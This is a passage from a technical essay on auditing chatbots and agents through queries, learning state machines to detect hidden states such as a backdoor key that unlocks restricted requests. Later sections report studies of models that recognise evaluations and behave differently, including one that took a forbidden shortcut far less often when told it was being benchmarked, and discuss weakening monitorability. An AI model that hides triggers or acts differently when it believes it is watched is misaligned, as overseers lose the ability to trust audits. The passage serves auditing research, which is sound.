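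L* can test whether a key matters by making a request with and without one. If no request in the logs follows a key, a passive learner has no evidence that the key matters, however many logs it has. If it then merges two states, that means only that the logs showed no clear difference between them.

With the settings that Huang and colleagues use, the Hoeffding test behind Alergia separates two histories with 20 visits each only if some frequency differs by more than 0.61. The test never separates a history that occurs only once, because the threshold is then above 1 and frequencies can't differ by more than 1. Rare histories, where a backdoor would show up, are therefore the easiest to merge by mistake.

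More logs reduce sampling error but can't supply missing tests. E. Mark Gold proved that positive examples alone are not enough to identify every regular language. Any set of logs fits both a machine that accepts everything and one that accepts only those logs, and passive learners use their own rules to choose a machine between these two. Cryptographic hardness results are a separate obstacle to learning from random examples.

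Merging states can also create paths that no agent took. Huang and colleagues used a DFA to look for runs that broke retail service rules, and checked every suspected violation against the original log. They confirmed violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. Anyone who uses a state machine learned from logs as evidence about a particular run needs to check that run's log too.

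### What it would take to query an agent

L* needs a reset before each query, and for an agent this reset has to cover its notes and any files, databases and accounts it can change. This is fairly easy in a virtual machine, since the auditor can restore a saved copy. The auditor can't do this with a live website or a real inbox, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

The environment also has to respond in the same way each time. If a search tool returns different results between runs, the agent may act differently for reasons unrelated to its history. Replaying recorded tool responses fixes this only while the agent makes the calls in the recording. If it makes a call that wasn't recorded, the auditor needs a simulator or a real copy of the tool.

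An auditor chooses the user's messages and perhaps the tools' results, but not the agent's actions. The auditor may be able to write those actions into the context, as with a chatbot's earlier replies, provided that the files and databases match them. The auditor must also turn each symbol back into an actual message or tool result. ATLAS stores common commands for each type of action, which would be a useful start, but one command may not behave like others of the same type.

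Learning by queries would also take many runs. A machine with 25 states and 24 event types, like the one for SWE-agent, needs a table of about 3,125 cells if five suffixes are enough to separate the states. Even if the agent showed the behaviour being tested either 10% or 90% of the time in every cell, a majority vote would need 21 runs per cell to keep the chance of any error in the table below 1%. The total would be roughly 66,000 runs, compared with the 240 from which ATLAS learned its 12 chains.

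Learning a machine from existing logs and testing only the merges that matter most would take much less work. In the example, the auditor could restore two logged runs to just after the second message, one with a key and one without, and make the same request in both. If the agent grants every request in one run and refuses every request in the other, a few repetitions are enough to show that the machine has merged two different states.

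## What may an auditor conclude, and is the result stable enough?

Suppose an auditor queries a chatbot and finds that it behaves like the latch, with three states and a distinguishing suffix for every pair of states. The auditor wants to say what the chatbot carries from one message to the next. The automaton supports some such claims much better than others.

### From different answers to different internal states

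The argument has three premises. It starts with two histories, such as n and k, and a request that the system refuses after one and grants after the other.

| Premise | How it can fail | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The answers really differ | One reply was a fluke | Repeat both queries |
| Both runs began in the same state | The system kept notes from an earlier run | Restore a saved copy, or swap the order of the runs |
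| Everything after the two histories was the same | The provider changed a setting between the runs | Alternate between the two histories |

If all three hold, the different answers can only come from something the system kept from the history, so its internal states after n and k differ. If the system samples its replies, the same argument applies to how often it gives each answer.

The conclusion is about the whole system. If the provider runs a filter that scans each conversation for the key, the filter may be the latch, and the language model may play no part in it. An auditor who only sends messages can't tell whether the latch is in the filter or in the model.

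The argument also gives a lower bound on memory. If n histories lead to n different behavioural states, the system needs at least n internal states, and therefore at least log₂ n bits. For the recurrent network with at least 118 behavioural states, the bound is just under seven bits. The latch's three states require 1.58 bits, but Open and Granted differ only in the current answer, so an auditor interested only in later answers should count two states, or one bit.

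This bound assumes that a history determines the internal state. Suppose a system stores a single bit and sets it by a coin toss whose bias depends on the conversation. Ten conversations with ten different biases lead to ten different distributions of replies, so the auditor can distinguish ten histories even though the system stores only one bit. A chatbot could work like this if it samples private notes that the auditor can neither see nor choose. The auditor then has to count linearly independent rows of the Hankel matrix instead of distinct rows, because the number of linearly independent rows can't exceed the number of internal states.

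An auditor can conclude much less from a merge, because an untried suffix may still separate the two histories. Even if no suffix does, the model may still store the difference, so a merge doesn't show that the model has discarded it. Merrill and Tsilivis's networks used several internal states for one behavioural state, and the language models that Balcells and colleagues studied often held more information about a source than they used in their predictions.

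### Recurrent networks and transformers

In Weiss and colleagues' description, a recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings is a state machine whose states are its hidden vectors. Each vector determines all the network's later answers, so it belongs to exactly one behavioural state. A split between two histories therefore shows that their vectors differ, and an auditor with access to the vectors can look for the boundary between the two states. The split is informative about the network's internals because the network could have mapped both histories to the same vector.

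A transformer's stored context differs after n and nn regardless of its training, so a split between them only confirms that existing difference. The memory bound is also uninformative, because recording a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up to 15.6 bits.

For a transformer, the interesting question is which of the stored differences affect its answers. A long conversation contains thousands of details, and an automaton with three states implies that almost none of them affect how the model answers later requests. The auditor would learn a lot if this were confirmed, but it depends on merges, which queries can't prove. The splits are certain, but the auditor learns little about storage from them.

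The auditor can draw a different conclusion if an agent replaces its old messages with a short summary. If a suffix still separates two histories afterwards, then the summary, or some other file the agent keeps, has preserved the difference, and the auditor can look for it there.

### How to measure stability

An extraction is stable if the automaton stays the same under changes that shouldn't affect the system's states, such as a new random seed, new test strings or a different order of queries. A new wording for the symbol n is also such a change if n is supposed to stand for any ordinary message.

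Changing a probability threshold or a decoding rule changes which automaton is correct, but an auditor should still vary them to see which splits remain. If the answers are exact, adding suffixes can split states but never merge them.

The number of states is the easiest thing to compare between runs, but very different machines can have the same number. For example, one run could recover the three-state latch, and another could return a three-state machine that grants a request only if it comes directly after a key.

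| Prefix | State in the latch | State in the other machine |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Locked | A |
| n | Locked | A |
| k | Open | B |
| kn | Open | A |
| kr | Granted | C |
| krr | Granted | A |

These six prefixes form 15 pairs, and the two machines agree on whether to split or merge only eight of them. This measure overstates agreement between large automata, because they split nearly every pair. Two machines that sorted prefixes at random into 100 equally common states would agree on about 98% of pairs. It is better to report the merges separately. Here, of the eight pairs that at least one machine merges, both merge only one, ε and n.

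Whenever two machines disagree about whether two strings lead to the same state, the auditor can test them against the system. The machine that splits k from kn predicts that the system grants kr and refuses knr. The latch merges k and kn, so it predicts the same answer to kr and knr. At least one machine must be wrong, and querying the system on both strings shows which.

The auditor can also search the two automata together for strings on which they disagree, then work out how often such strings occur in ordinary use. This frequency measures how much the disagreement matters in practice, although a rare trigger would hardly change it.

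### Do published extractions pass these checks?

The best evidence on repeated runs comes from Bhattamishra and colleagues, who ran their learner ten times at each sample size. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the number of states.

| Language | Target | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, 2 kinds, depth 4 | 32 | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 32.0 ± 0 | 32.0 ± 0 |
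| Brackets, 4 kinds, depth 3 | 86 | 37.4 ± 14.1 | 85.6 ± 1.3 | 86.0 ± 0 |
| Parity | 2 | 2.0 ± 0 | 2.0 ± 0 | 18.3 ± 15.7 |

With 1,000 examples, results varied between runs for only one of the eight languages, parity. Parity also shows that stable results can be wrong. With 100 examples, all ten runs agreed on two states, and all ten were wrong because none had seen a string that exposed the transformer's mistakes. Repeating an extraction with the same number of examples can't reveal mistakes that take more examples to find, so increasing that number is the more important check.

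Repetition helps when the runs make different mistakes. In Zuurmond's experiment, 81 of 200 runs returned an automaton that didn't match the intended language. At that rate, five independent runs would all fail about 1% of the time, and comparing their automata would produce strings to test on the network.

The evidence on thresholds and decoding rules is less reassuring. The automaton learned from one SPiCe network had one state at one setting and 152 at a stricter one. When Bhattamishra and colleagues tried top-p values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the results changed more for the 1-billion-parameter language model than for the 7-billion-parameter one.

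The closest evidence on how the wording of symbols affects the result comes from other kinds of experiment. Adding a space before a word changed GPT-2's most likely completions, and Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct in up to 16.4% of cases. If rewording changed each answer independently at that rate, the chance of all 17 answers in the latch's table staying the same would be less than 5%. A chatbot's refusals may be more consistent than its answers to benchmark questions, but an auditor would have to measure this.

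State counts can't show whether two runs merged the same histories. Wickramasinghe and colleagues' repeated extractions are more informative, because two automata that accept the same strings also agree on every pair of prefixes.

### Using a planted machine as a control

An auditor can test the whole procedure on a system whose states are known. The 180 networks that Weiss and colleagues trained on random automata nearly meet this condition. When the networks had learned well, the extracted automata usually had the right number of states. But for one group of small LSTMs, whose average test accuracy rounded to 100%, the extracted automata averaged 10.8 states instead of five. For one group of large GRUs, the average was 4.9, so at least one of the ten extractions returned too few states.

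These results are hard to interpret because a network trained on a five-state machine doesn't necessarily have five states. The extra states are probably real errors in the networks, but the missing state could come from an error in either the learner or the network.

A cleaner control puts the latch in ordinary software around the chatbot, so that a short program decides when to grant a request. The auditor then runs the full extraction without using this knowledge. If the extraction doesn't return three states, something is wrong with the symbols, the classifier that reads the replies, or the handling of noise.

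The auditor could next train the latch into a copy of the model and lengthen the key until the extraction stops finding the latch. This would show how well hidden a state can be before the method misses it. Running the same extraction on the unmodified model would show how many states the extraction reports when nobody has planted any.

### Checking one property

Many audits don't need the complete automaton. An auditor may only want to know whether a chatbot ever grants a restricted request before receiving a key. For such questions, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis developed black-box checking, which combines learning with a search for violations.

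*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to neural networks. The auditor writes the property as a DFA that accepts every permitted string. Each time L* proposes a hypothesis automaton, a program searches for a string that the hypothesis accepts and the property DFA rejects.

Suppose the hypothesis accepts nnr, which contains no key. The auditor sends nnr to the system. If the system grants the request, the auditor has found a real violation and can stop. If the system refuses, nnr is a counterexample that L* uses to improve the hypothesis.

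If the hypothesis accepts no forbidden strings, the program tests random strings to find one that the system accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Any remaining violation must be such a string. If it finds none, the auditor has a PAC guarantee that violations are rare among random strings. A reported violation is certain, even if the automaton that led to it is inaccurate.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 networks on random DFAs with up to 30 states and tested them against 138 properties. They compared their method with random testing alone and with extracting an automaton before checking it. Each attempt could take up to ten minutes.

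| Method | Properties with a violation found | Average time | Average queries | Average length of the violating string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 286,063 | 111 |
| Extracting first, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Checking during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 28,318 | 11 |

Checking during extraction was fast and found short violations, but it missed at least 13 that random testing found. An auditor with enough time should use both. The automaton can also show that a violation is part of a pattern. In one network, the string abcee was a violation, and abce formed a loop in the automaton. Repeating abce up to 100 times before the final e produced a violation every time. Such repeating violations appeared in 81 of the 109 cases.

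In a second experiment, seven networks had learned to recognise chains of contact between people, such as those that might spread a disease. A two-state hypothesis was enough to reveal violations in every network. The violations were two symbols long and involved pairs of people with no recorded contact. Finding one took 0.41 seconds on average, compared with about 11 minutes when an automaton was extracted first.

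### Comparing two versions of a model

To find out what an update has changed, the easiest first step for an auditor is to send the old version's queries to the new one. Any answer that changes is a difference in behaviour, provided the usual checks rule out noise. If the new version also passes a W-method test suite built from the old automaton, it behaves identically to that automaton, provided it has no more states than the suite allows for.

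The auditor can learn a second automaton and search for strings on which the two differ. Bhattamishra and colleagues did this with their two pretrained models. For one kind of bracket, 99 of the first 100 differences were mistakes by the smaller model. For parity they found no clear pattern, so a list of differences doesn't always lead to an explanation.

The auditor also has to confirm each difference by testing the models. When Bhattamishra and colleagues used the automata to predict up to 500 errors per model and language, the models made between 83% and 100% of the predicted errors. The share was lowest for brackets, where many predictions concerned strings longer than those the learner had sampled.

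When answers are probabilities, the comparison works best if the auditor sorts them into fixed classes. Carrasco and colleagues prove that two language models then give answers in the same class after every prefix if and only if they have the same quotient automaton. There is no such guarantee if the auditor instead treats answers within a tolerance as equal. For example, if the two versions were the memoryless and counting models, an auditor who compared their numbers of states would report an enormous change, although their answers are always similar.

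### What if the model recognises the test?

L* sends strings that no user would write, such as krkrkr, possibly thousands of them. A model could recognise this as a test and behave differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

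An auditor needs evaluation invariance, which means that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluation awareness. Considering that it might be in a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does.

The evidence on invariance is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut and added one line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

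Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that just telling OpenAI's agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing the evaluation's purpose changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. This finding may be compatible with peralice's, because peralice's line also describes what the benchmark measures. All six models Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, so a model that recognises a test doesn't always look safer than it is.

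In automata terms, a sign that a test is under way is part of the prefix. If the sign changes later answers, "being tested" is one of the system's behavioural states. The auditor can give the sign its own symbol, t, and compare each history with and without it. If a request gets the same answer after history k as after tk, and the same answer after n as after tn, the model is invariant to that sign for those histories.

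Test recognition undermines merges more than splits. If the chatbot refuses a request after n and grants it after k in the same test format, it has carried some difference forward. The difference might only be that k looks more like a test than n does, so the auditor should also try an equally odd phrase that isn't the key. But if the chatbot refuses everything whenever it suspects a test, L* will find a single state and miss the latch.

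More realistic queries reduce this risk. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that starts from real conversations with identifying details removed. An auditor could take the ordinary messages for n from such conversations, and put the key and the request where a user might write them. Keeping the queries realistic becomes harder as L* requires stranger sequences, and the auditor can never be certain that every sign of a test is gone.

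### Are answers enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. How strong this objection is depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

To show that a system carries a difference forward, an auditor needs only two histories that lead to different answers when followed by the same suffix. Anyone with the same access can repeat the test without interpreting the model's activations. The activations alone would be weaker evidence, because finding the difference there doesn't show that it affects any answer.

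Black-box access can't show that a system has no further hidden state, because an untried suffix could still expose some. It also misses whatever a model works out but doesn't reveal. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes.

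Internal access can also help when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. An outside auditor can't do this by sending messages.

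Even an auditor with the weights can't check a real network against an automaton exhaustively, so internal access mainly helps them choose better queries and explain the results.

Auditing by queries doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, an advantage that may become more important. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they expected. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning have less to work with if the model writes less of it down. A distinguishing suffix can still reveal a difference in hidden state, as long as that difference eventually affects an answer.

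An auditor who finds a split between two histories from outside can also ask the developer to record the activations after each history and find out which difference in the activations changes the answer. This is a narrower request than asking for the whole model.
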